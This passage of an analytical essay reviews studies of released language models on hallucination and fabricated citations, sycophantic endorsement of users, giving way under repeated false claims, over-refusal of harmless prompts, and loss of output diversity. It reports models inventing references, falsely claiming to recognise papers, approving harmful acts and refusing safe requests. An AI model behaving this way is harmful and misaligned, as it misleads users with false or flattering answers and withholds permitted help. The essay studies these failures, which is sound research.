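People do not produce reliable mathematics or scholarship unaided either, although the essay contrasted the programs with the human mind. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, the repaired one grew to more than 500 pages, and a formal check confirmed the theorem only in November 2026. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians have to take much of their subject on trust because no one can check all of it personally. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this problem a "trust bottleneck".

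Human reviewers can also miss errors that a simple search would expose. An audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found that about one in 277 biomedical papers published in early 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The sharpest rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools. Retraction Watch describes a case in which the editors of an education journal published their own editorial with at least nine wrong or invented references out of 31. Language models may well have produced many of these references, but neither the people who signed the papers nor those who approved them removed the errors.

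Needing outside checks therefore does not distinguish models from people. A defender of the essay could point out that people invented the checks, and that a mathematician knows which theorem was intended before comparing it with the code. Those are real differences in how people and models now divide the work, but they give no reason to expect more false answers from the combined system.

Checks of this kind also need an agreed standard. Lean provides one for proofs, and a library catalogue provides one for whether a book exists. There is no such standard for Watumull's question of whether it would be moral to terraform Mars, so no program could have checked the answer, though a search engine could have found more opinions.

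## Measurements of released models on factual questions

A question about a date or a chemical compound, unlike Watumull's question about Mars, has an answer that testers can look up. They can ask released models thousands of such questions and count the false answers and refusals. This is the most direct test of the claim that language models produce truths and falsehoods alike, but a model's ranking depends heavily on how the testers combine the two counts.

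### Scoring false answers and abstentions together

As Kalai and colleagues found, most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, separates refusals from wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page with the current results, divides responses into right, wrong, partly right and not attempted, and defines

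hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. The page also gives each model's accuracy (the share of all questions it got right) and a net score from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the net score, wrong answers lower it, and refusals don't affect it. A score of 0 means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

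A model can answer more questions correctly and fewer wrongly than another model and still have a higher hallucination rate, because the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. Suppose model A gets 40 questions out of 100 right and 15 wrong, and declines 45. Its hallucination rate is 15/60, or 25%. If model B gets 80 right and 12 wrong, and declines 8, its rate is 12/20, or 60%.

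A model can also get a worse rate by sensibly choosing to answer. If it has a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and answers them all, it will get about 30 wrong and decline none, so its rate is 100%. Declining all 100 would cut the rate to zero, but the model would lose about 70 right answers. A very small model can therefore get a low rate by declining nearly everything. In an earlier set of results, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights.

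GPT-5.5 had the opposite profile, with high accuracy and a high hallucination rate. Earlier in 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked it first for accuracy, at 57%. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026), which cites the company's figures, gives it a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. If the 57% and the 86% describe the same setting, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and left only 6% unanswered or partly answered.

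In the current results, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The net score appears to be the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so Fable 5.2 answered about 12% incorrectly. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of incorrect answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, is therefore roughly 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%.

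*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives the more exact figure for Carbon, which Google had not yet released in mid-November. It reports that no other model with an accuracy of at least 45% had a lower rate. The rate covers only the questions Carbon did not get right. Since its accuracy was at least 45%, Carbon hallucinated on at most 2.3% of all questions, rather than 4.2% of the time as Voss writes. Carbon's accuracy cannot be much above 66%, because its net score would then have put it ahead of one of the three versions of Fable 5.2 at the top of the ranking.

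The table puts these estimates together, as percentages of all questions except in the last two columns.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (original test) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57 | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 45 to 66 | 1 to 2 | 33 to 53 | 4 | 43 to 64 |

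Whether Fable 5.2 or Carbon is the better model depends on the cost of a false answer. The net score charges one point for each, so Fable 5.2 wins. Kalai and colleagues' penalty for a reader who wants at least 90% confidence is nine points, and at that price Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, while Carbon would score somewhere between 24 and 53. (Fable 5.2 might of course decline more questions if its prompt announced such a penalty.)

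Models show little sign of having memorised the questions Artificial Analysis has made public. When the company launched version 1.1 in October 2026, it compared the scores of 86 models on public and private questions and found an average difference of 0.2 points. More effort at answering time makes little difference to recall, since Fable 5.2 answered 79%, 78% and 77% of questions correctly at its three highest effort settings.

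The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers performance in cases that users had flagged. These cases can show whether a new model repeats old mistakes, but they are a poor guide to how often it errs in ordinary use, because people mostly flag conversations in which something went wrong.

### What the spread among models implies

These models' hallucination rates run from 1% to 94%, so being a language model does not fix the rate of false answers. The cause of the differences is much harder to identify, because the models also differ in size, data and rewards, and their makers do not publish every design. Google has not disclosed the architecture of Gemini 3 Pro, which had an accuracy of 56% on the original test and a hallucination rate of 88%. Its successors' rate of 4% could come from different rewards, a different architecture or both.

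GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are easier to compare because their sizes are public. GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion of its 753 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek V4 Pro uses about 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion. A post on arrowtsx.dev attributes DeepSeek's much higher rate to its size and to training on large amounts of factual text, which supposedly teaches a model to always have an answer. The post's demonstration is a single request for a Python program whose requirements could not all be met. GLM-5.2 pointed out the problem after about 800 tokens of reasoning, while DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned for 7,700 tokens and wrote the program anyway. Comparing two models on one prompt cannot separate the effect of size from that of their other differences.

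Experiments described earlier are a better guide. On the same scale, GPT-5-mini had a hallucination rate of 25% on SimpleQA when Kalai and colleagues gave it no instructions about scoring, and 98% when they told it to guess. Both rates came from the same network and weights, yet the gap is as wide as the one between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama with two different rewards, its rates were 27% and 100% with no documents to read. Instructions and rewards could therefore account for most of the spread among released models without any difference in design, although nobody has shown that they do.

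The models have also become more accurate and less prone to hallucination at the same time. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Anthropic led because its models hallucinated less, while OpenAI and xAI relied on accuracy. Buyers then had to choose between higher accuracy and fewer hallucinations. xAI's Grok 4 was the most accurate model, and Artificial Analysis suggested that its size, reportedly three trillion weights, might explain its lead.

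Fable 5.2 got far more questions right than GPT-5.5 and about a third as many wrong, while declining or half-answering only slightly more. Its questions were also harder, because version 1.1 dropped those that had become too easy. The Chomsky essay implied that a developer could reduce one failure only by increasing the other, and these two models are a counterexample. The scores don't show how Anthropic did it, and Fable 5.2 still over-generates, giving false answers to 12% of the questions.

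### Which published failures have faded

Much of what people believe about language models comes from papers on models that few people still use. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) took 50 widely cited findings and reran each test on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend in effect size against model release date. They counted a finding as expired if the trend's value on 30 September 2026 was a fifth of the original effect or less.

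By that rule, 22 of the findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) had persisted and 3 (6%) had grown stronger. The three that grew stronger, none of which is about factual answers, are that models rate their own writing higher when acting as judges, give praise that follows the user's preferences, and pick random numbers unevenly.

Several findings about factual errors in language models are now out of date. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. With the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some other models still did. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on the results, interprets them as showing that leading models invent citations at a rate at or near zero. Models had also largely stopped missing facts in the middle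 of long documents. They no longer under-generated in Arabic by giving noticeably more non-answers than in English.

The weakened findings include hallucinations in niche subjects, invented names of software packages, failures on two-hop questions (such as "What is the profession of John's mother?"), and the "reversal curse". A model with the reversal curse can name a famous actor's mother but cannot name her son when given her name, because its training text nearly always stated the fact in the first direction.

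Queen and Zou call the reversal curse and the two-hop problem "structural limits". That is a hypothesis about their cause, and such hypotheses have often been wrong. Letter counting looked just as structural, but it is now on the list of expired failures. Failures that shrink slowly while others disappear are still a reasonable place to look for effects of the architecture. The reversal curse is a better candidate than the two-hop problem, because a model can often get around the two-hop problem by writing down the intermediate fact, but a model that cannot recall a fact in one direction has nothing useful to write down.

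The study probably makes progress look somewhat broader than it is. Developers read widely cited papers and can train new models on the kinds of questions that earlier models got wrong. An expired finding therefore shows that a failure has become rare on the original test, but a slightly different test may still produce it. The verdicts also describe a trend across the 20 models, so an expired effect can remain strong in one of them.

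The findings that expired did so an average of about 16 months after publication, according to Gubailovsky's report in the Russian magazine TechInsider (2026). Many were already out of date when published. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old, or nearly 16 months, when the results appeared online. The share of publications that tested models at least a year old rose from 16% in 2023 to 69% in 2026. When a journal reports an alarming error rate, it helps to check first which model was tested.

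### References that do not exist

Models did much worse on a test of biomedical references than in Queen and Zou's literature reviews. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published papers and asked the models to supply it in full, without web search. A program then searched four indexes for the title, and people checked the near matches. A reference counted as fabricated if no index had the paper.

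The models fabricated references in 55.4% of the 24,518 responses. With refusals included in the total, the fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B. Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time, so 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a fabrication rate of 13.0% and hardly ever declined, so the references it gave were more likely to be real than those from Opus 4.8.

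The older Claude Opus 4.6 shows what that caution cost. It hardly ever declined, and it named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of its responses. Topaz and colleagues' figures imply that it fabricated between 13% and 22%. Opus 4.8 can have named a real paper in at most 38% of its responses. Compared with its predecessor, it gave at most 12 percentage points fewer inventions and at least 40 points fewer real papers. This is the trade-off of the Chomsky essay at a very poor rate of exchange, unless Opus 4.8 had also lost much of what Opus 4.6 knew. (The models did not all see exactly the same mix of passages, so the comparison is rough.)

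Models also often got details wrong when they cited real papers. Among references to real papers with working identifiers, the journal was right in 97% and the year in 96%, but the list of authors in only 52%. Typically the model named the first author correctly and invented the rest. The scoring accepted "et al." after the first author, so a model could have avoided these errors by writing that instead. Opus 4.6, the best model by this measure, got every field right in only 54.6% of its responses, and GPT-5.5 did so in 48.1%.

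The models mostly invented new references rather than just repeating false ones from their training text. For 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was a fabrication that the researchers had found in print, but the models rarely reproduced it. Among models of different sizes from the same developer, the smallest produced the fewest real references. The rate of real references was 2.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. This counts against arrowtsx.dev's view that bigger models are the problem, and it fits Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that models invent references partly because they cannot store everything.

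The 55% and "at or near zero" results differ partly because the biomedical test used older models. Its newest model came out in May 2026, before GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the five released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% on average, well below the figure for the whole group. The tasks also differ. A model writing a literature review can pick works it remembers well, whereas a model given a passage about a narrow point of pharmacology has to stay on that subject, and the prompt also required an identifier. The same model could therefore produce both results if it is reliable when choosing its own examples but not when the user chooses them.

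A small memory test suggests that some newer models are fairly good at separating what they have learned from what they have not. Konan et al. (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave models only the titles of 60 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 and named the first author of 27, always correctly. Fable 5.2 recognised 24 and named the first author of all 24 correctly. Neither recognised any of 20 invented titles. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol recognised none of the real papers. This would be under-generation if the models had learned about those papers, and proper abstention if they had not.

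The older Claude Opus 4.6 was less careful. While reviewing 284 submissions for the following year's conference, it wrote 19 times that it recognised the paper. All 19 papers had first appeared online three to nine months after the model's release, so these were false statements about its own memory. They resemble the behaviour of the familiarity signal in Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which could respond to a name when the network had no relevant fact.

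Invented references are becoming more common in print. An audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 hallucinated citations. These disproportionately credited scholars who were already prominent, as one would expect if models fill gaps with names that often appeared near a subject in their training data. Voss reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier.

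These totals measure the harm better than any benchmark does, but they are weak evidence about the networks and do not show that models are getting worse. They depend on how many people use a model, which model they use and whether they check its output. If the fabrication rate halves while five times as many authors rely on models, there will still be two and a half times as many false references. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of help from a language model.

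### Models that affirm and deny the same claim

The flat-earth example in the Chomsky essay could mean that a single trained model will produce both a true statement and its denial. Released models sometimes do this, and sampling alone can cause it. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" a probability of 40%, two sampled answers will disagree 48% of the time. With probabilities of 95% and 5%, they will still disagree about one time in ten. A model that contradicts itself between runs may therefore be giving substantial probability to both answers, in which case the fault is that it states each one as if it were certain.

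Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications, including the 50 most cited retracted papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt, and asked which had been retracted. The chatbots identified the retracted papers unreliably and gave different results for the same prompt. Retractions are probably unusually hard for a system that fits text to identify, because much of what people write about a highly cited paper dates from before its retraction and treats it as sound. A search of a retraction database would show which papers had been retracted.

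Contradictions within one conversation are a different problem, because the user's words may cause them. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* announces research that tested seven models in conversations longer than a single exchange. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026), which apparently describes the same research, reports that an answer that looks reliable in one exchange can become unstable after the user repeats a false claim.

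This seems to contradict Queen and Zou, who list the habit of abandoning correct answers when challenged among the expired findings, but both results could hold if models usually resist one challenge and give way after many. If a model had an independent 5% chance of giving way to each challenge, it would keep its answer in 95% of single-challenge tests but give way at least once in about 40% of ten-challenge tests. A trend across 20 models can also hide a few that give way easily.

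The University of Arizona describes the weakness as one of the models' "intrinsic limitations". Tests of released assistants cannot establish that it is intrinsic, because post-training may have rewarded those assistants for agreeing with the user. An experimenter could look for the cause by repeating the same falsehoods to a base model and to versions of it trained with different rewards, and counting the repetitions before each one agreed.

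## Measurements of released models on moral and open-ended questions

According to the Chomsky essay, chatbots endorse right and wrong decisions alike unless their makers stop them from committing to anything. There is no reference list of correct moral verdicts, but testers can check whether a model's verdicts are consistent. For a 2023 paper, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. They also influenced the judgments of people who read them, although most of these readers thought they would have judged the same way without the advice.

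Thoughtful people disagree about that dilemma, and sampled answers can differ by chance. A stricter test uses disputes where most people agree about who was wrong and changes who tells the story.

### Two sides of one quarrel

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built such a test from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. They took 1,591 posts in which readers had found the writer not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. Eleven models, told to output only a verdict, then judged both versions. On average, the models found both narrators not at fault in 48% of the conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama-3-8B.

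Some of these double verdicts may be reasonable. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the retelling the mother describes a "much-needed night" with her coworkers. The retelling changes the emphasis as well as the narrator. The models also could not answer that nobody was at fault, although the forum allows that verdict.

The score also depends on how lenient a model is. A model that cleared 70% of narrators at random would clear both narrators in 49% of the conflicts, and one that blamed everybody would score zero, the best possible result. Leniency may explain more of the result than flattery does. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the user was no longer part of the conflict, the score fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama-3-8B, and it rose by one percentage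 point for Llama-3.3-70B. These models seem to side with whoever's account they read, whether or not that person is the user.

A second study from the same Stanford group, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), measured how often models approve of what users do. It tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 forum posts for which readers had blamed the writer, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The models endorsed the user's action in 51% of the forum posts and in 47% of the statements about harmful acts that received an explicit verdict.

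On requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it seems to be in percentage points. That would put the models' rate on advice at about 87%.

The 47% figure leaves out replies that took no side. The median model gave an explicit verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so a typical model openly endorsed roughly one in ten of them. That is still far too many, but the more common response was to pass no judgment. (Not all of those replies were evasive, since a statement does not always ask for a verdict.)

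The *Science* paper also reports an experiment in which 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Those who got endorsement rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Training models on users' ratings would therefore tend to reward endorsement.

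The experiments did not include a neutral chatbot, but Cheng and colleagues note that people often took neutral replies as approval. If so, a noncommittal reply can have much the same effect as one that endorses a wrong act.

### The same models in an app

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the ELEPHANT tests on newer models in April and May 2026. They tested each model through both the consumer app and the programming interface (API) that developers use. The table gives the percentage of about 1,000 quarrels in which the model cleared both sides. For 1,000 replies to people the forum had blamed, it also gives the percentage that were indirect, meaning that they hedged or softened their criticism or guidance.

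| Model | Cleared both sides, API | Cleared both sides, app | Indirect, API | Indirect, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1 | 20.9 | 39.4 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 | 38.3 | 33.1 | 64.3 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4 | 44.6 | 74.8 | 92.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 | 45.9 |

The apps gave the same result in all three repetitions for 91% of the quarrels, so chance does not explain the double verdicts. The architecture is also unlikely to explain the gap between app and API, since both offer nominally the same model. Apps often add instructions, memory and safety filters, but Klem and Peters could not tell which of these mattered.

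The figures for indirectness are less reliable than those for the verdicts, because GPT-4o had to score the replies for indirectness but not for verdicts. In a sample of 100 replies, it labelled 40 as indirect, while two human raters labelled 26 and 30, and it often disagreed with them about which replies were indirect.

Newer models showed less progress here than on the factual tests. Through the API, the rate of double verdicts rose from 15% for the older Claude model to 22% for the newer one, and from 65% for DeepSeek-V3 to 82% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Only Gemini's rate fell noticeably, from 15% to 11%. Small changes mean little because the models belong to different product tiers and the sets of quarrels were not identical.

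Training can apparently affect two-sided endorsement. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project by Wang, reports less of it in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, than in DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same base.

### Whether one failure replaces the other

If the essay were right about the trade-off, models that endorsed both sides less often would hedge more. But in three of the four models that Klem and Peters tested, both failures were more common in the app. In the ELEPHANT results, Qwen2.5-7B cleared both narrators in 62% of the quarrels when forced to choose, and was indirect with both in 87% when it could reply freely. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the figures were 15% and 4%. Across all eleven models, the two rates had a correlation of about 0.47, so the failures tended to occur together, although eleven models are too few to establish this firmly.

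Training data may encourage both failures. Cheng and colleagues examined requests for advice in three preference datasets, where human raters or another language model had picked the better of two replies. The preferred replies were indirect 58% of the time, compared with 54% for the rejected ones, and offered emotional validation 38% of the time, compared with 33%. These gaps are small, but training can amplify a small, consistent preference. In the simulated shop, training on user satisfaction likewise increased both false promises and vague language.

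Attempts to fix one failure sometimes worsened the other. Cheng and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better answer in each pair over the worse one. The percentages in the table are shares of the two-sided quarrels.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Cleared both sides | Indirect with both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 68 | 54 |
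| Trained against indirectness | 75 | 4 |
| Trained against validation | 10 (mostly gave no verdict) | 4 |
| Trained against several kinds of sycophancy | 0 (mostly gave no verdict) | 1 |

The version that hedged less endorsed both sides more often, and the versions that did so less often mostly stopped giving the verdict they were asked for. The essay predicted this pattern. But none of these versions had learned from examples of consistent moral judgment. When Cheng and colleagues trained models on everyday dilemmas to favour a particular value, training for responsibility worked best, cutting the rate of double endorsement to 23%. Those models could answer only yes or no, so they did not improve by withholding a verdict. They may have improved partly by blaming both sides more often, which the score does not count.

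### Refusing harmless requests

Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests, which can cause over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) measures this with 250 safe prompts such as "How do I kill a Python process?", where "kill" means to stop a program. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, because a model that answered every prompt would show no over-refusal on the safe ones.

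Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright when given the standard instructions from its developer, Meta, and 14% without them. Those few sentences of instructions therefore accounted for more than half of the refusals.

OR-Bench (2024) applies the same idea on a much larger scale, with 80,000 prompts that only seem harmful and 600 that are. Across the models tested, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was close to 0.9. This is probably the best evidence for the essay's trade-off, since it means that when developers made models safer, they mostly also made them refuse more harmless prompts. But it covers only what developers had achieved by 2024, so it doesn't show the best that anyone could achieve.

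OpenAI changed its safety training method when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier models complied or refused based mainly on the request, which works badly for dual-use questions, where the same words could come from a curious student or a poisoner. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that scores the answer instead. The reward rises with how much the answer helps the user and falls in proportion to how dangerous it is. Help can be indirect, such as explaining why the model will not give certain details and suggesting a safer course. If asked, a model trained this way can list which cleaning products are dangerous to mix without describing how to collect the gas.

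GPT-5 was safer on dual-use prompts than o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse. It was also substantially more helpful, and its mistakes were less severe. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, but OpenAI's controlled experiments also favoured the new method. Changing what developers rewarded therefore reduced both failures, which the essay implied would require moral reasoning inside the system.

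Other developers and researchers also increasingly train models to give reasons and safer alternatives instead of a bare refusal, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026). The paper's own method adjusts the network's activations during generation so that the reply still refuses, but explains why and offers something constructive.

### Silence on contested questions

A model may not give a verdict on who is right because it has none, or because its training and instructions discourage it from giving one. Prompting can help separate these explanations. By default, GPT-4o's replies to requests for advice were indirect 78 percentage points more often than people's. When Cheng and colleagues told it to be less indirect where appropriate, its replies were indirect 14 points less often than people's. They count this as a failure because the model applied the instruction everywhere, regardless of context.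 The result still shows that GPT-4o could give direct advice and that its hedging was a default.

Companies have openly said that they want some of this reticence. Aaronson attributed ChatGPT's neutrality to concern about customer complaints. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guidelines for model behaviour, gave a more principled rule in 2025. The model should describe the main views on questions such as euthanasia without taking a side, but answer plainly if asked whether slavery was wrong. ChatGPT's noncommittal reply about terraforming Mars would be correct under that rule.

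Companies either apply such policies very differently or succeed to different degrees. In Liang and colleagues' test of political opinions, the model that hedged most did so more than twice as often as the model that hedged least.

But a model can state a verdict without having judged the quarrel. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used through the API, cleared both parties in 82% of quarrels, so a person it clears learns very little. That person would lose almost nothing if the model gave no verdict, and might be spared false reassurance if they did not mistake its silence for approval. If a model's verdicts did depend on the facts of the quarrel, its silence would withhold something useful. The case for a policy of silence therefore depends on how good the model's judgment is, and the two-sided test measures only one part of that.

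### How alike the answers are

A model can also under-generate by producing a narrow range of answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar pairs of lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same sentence.

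In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the answers and saw two main clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the request with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The rest were spread over sculptors, pickpockets, weavers, fires and many rarer images, rather than forming a second cluster. The researchers also tried eleven other topics and found that answers about time were among the least varied, so the choice of time as an example favors the hivemind thesis.

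Their more serious objection is that a similarity of 0.8 is less extreme than Jiang and colleagues' comparison makes it look. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2, but two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs of answers in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still a real effect, but it is much smaller than it first appeared.

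Neither study compares the models' answers with people's, so nobody can yet say how much narrower the models are than the people whose text they learned from. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a model that fits human text should do so often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Base models and the assistants made from them

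Comparing an assistant with its own base model requires no human answers. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions. They first asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 replies. The base model's choices were spread fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. Llama-Instruct, Meta's own assistant, chose 7 most of the time.

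They then had the models play hide-and-seek with seven hiding places, against a program that could see each model's probabilities and always searched the likeliest place. A perfectly unpredictable player would escape about 86% of the time. The table gives the results for the versions with 70 billion weights. The three Tulu models come from successive stages of another developer's post-training.

| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Escaped the seeker (%) |
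|---|---|
| Base | 75.5 |
| Tulu, after example answers | 53.1 |
| Tulu, after preference training | 34.9 |
| Tulu, final version | 33.2 |
| Llama-Instruct | 31.0 |

All five models have the same architecture, so post-training must have caused the loss. Predictability is a failure here, although it helps users who want a correct fact.

West and Potts also held poetry contests, in which people compared five short poems from each of three models on each of four topics. On every topic, the base model wrote the poem judged most original but never the one judged most pleasant. Raters' overall preferences had a slight negative correlation with originality (−0.08) and a somewhat stronger positive correlation with pleasantness (0.34). Four topics provide only weak evidence about poetry, but the results suggest how training on preferences could make writing more uniform.

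The effect of such preferences can be calculated. Suppose the base model gives an answer y the probability p(y). Preference training typically rewards good answers and penalises the model for moving away from the base model. If r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the model that does best gives y a probability proportional to

p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer answers the base model finds likelier, even among equally correct ones. If all the answers are equally good, but raters add a bonus of α · log p(y) for familiarity, the new probability is proportional to

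p(y)^(1 + α/β)

If three equally good metaphors have base probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the new probabilities are about 78%, 20% and 2%. Sampling from the base model at a temperature of 0.5 would give the same probabilities, but here the narrowing is in the weights. More ratings of the same kind would not remove it, because the raters' preference is real and the model has learned it correctly.

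Other stages of training besides preference training also reduce diversity. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that diversity in OLMo-2-7B, an open model, fell after training on example answers, again after preference training, and again after the final round of rewards. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two lines of assistants that went through the same three stages. Training on example answers removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the "Think" line but only 38% in the "Instruct" line, which lost more in preference training. The paper suggests that the Think examples were too uniform because they came from two teacher models. The stage at which diversity is lost therefore depends on the data.

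Some of that loss was desirable. The Think model kept 36% of the base model's diversity on a set of school maths problems, but it got 92% of them right. When a question has one correct answer, most of the variety comes from wrong answers, so a model that converges on the correct answer is not under-generating.

### Bringing variety back

Post-training does not have to narrow output. "Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs" found that some models' output was more varied than the text it was supposed to match, and that further training on examples could bring variety closer to the target whether a model started with too much or too little. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several other approaches. Spectrum Tuning trains a model on many valid answers to the same request, DivPO favours good answers that are rare, and another method rewards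 novelty and surprise along with usefulness.

A user can also recover some variety without retraining the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains one way to do this, called Verbalized Sampling. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes and their probabilities, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. This might help partly because the earlier jokes are in the model's context when it writes the next one. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in one reply, the assistants' choices became much more even, although they repeated numbers less often than chance would predict.

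Schaeffer and colleagues tested simpler wording changes. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery lowered the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. They did not measure quality. The share of answers that a second model could not assign to any one idea roughly doubled, from 20% to at least 39%, so some of the added variety may be metaphors that are harder to understand.
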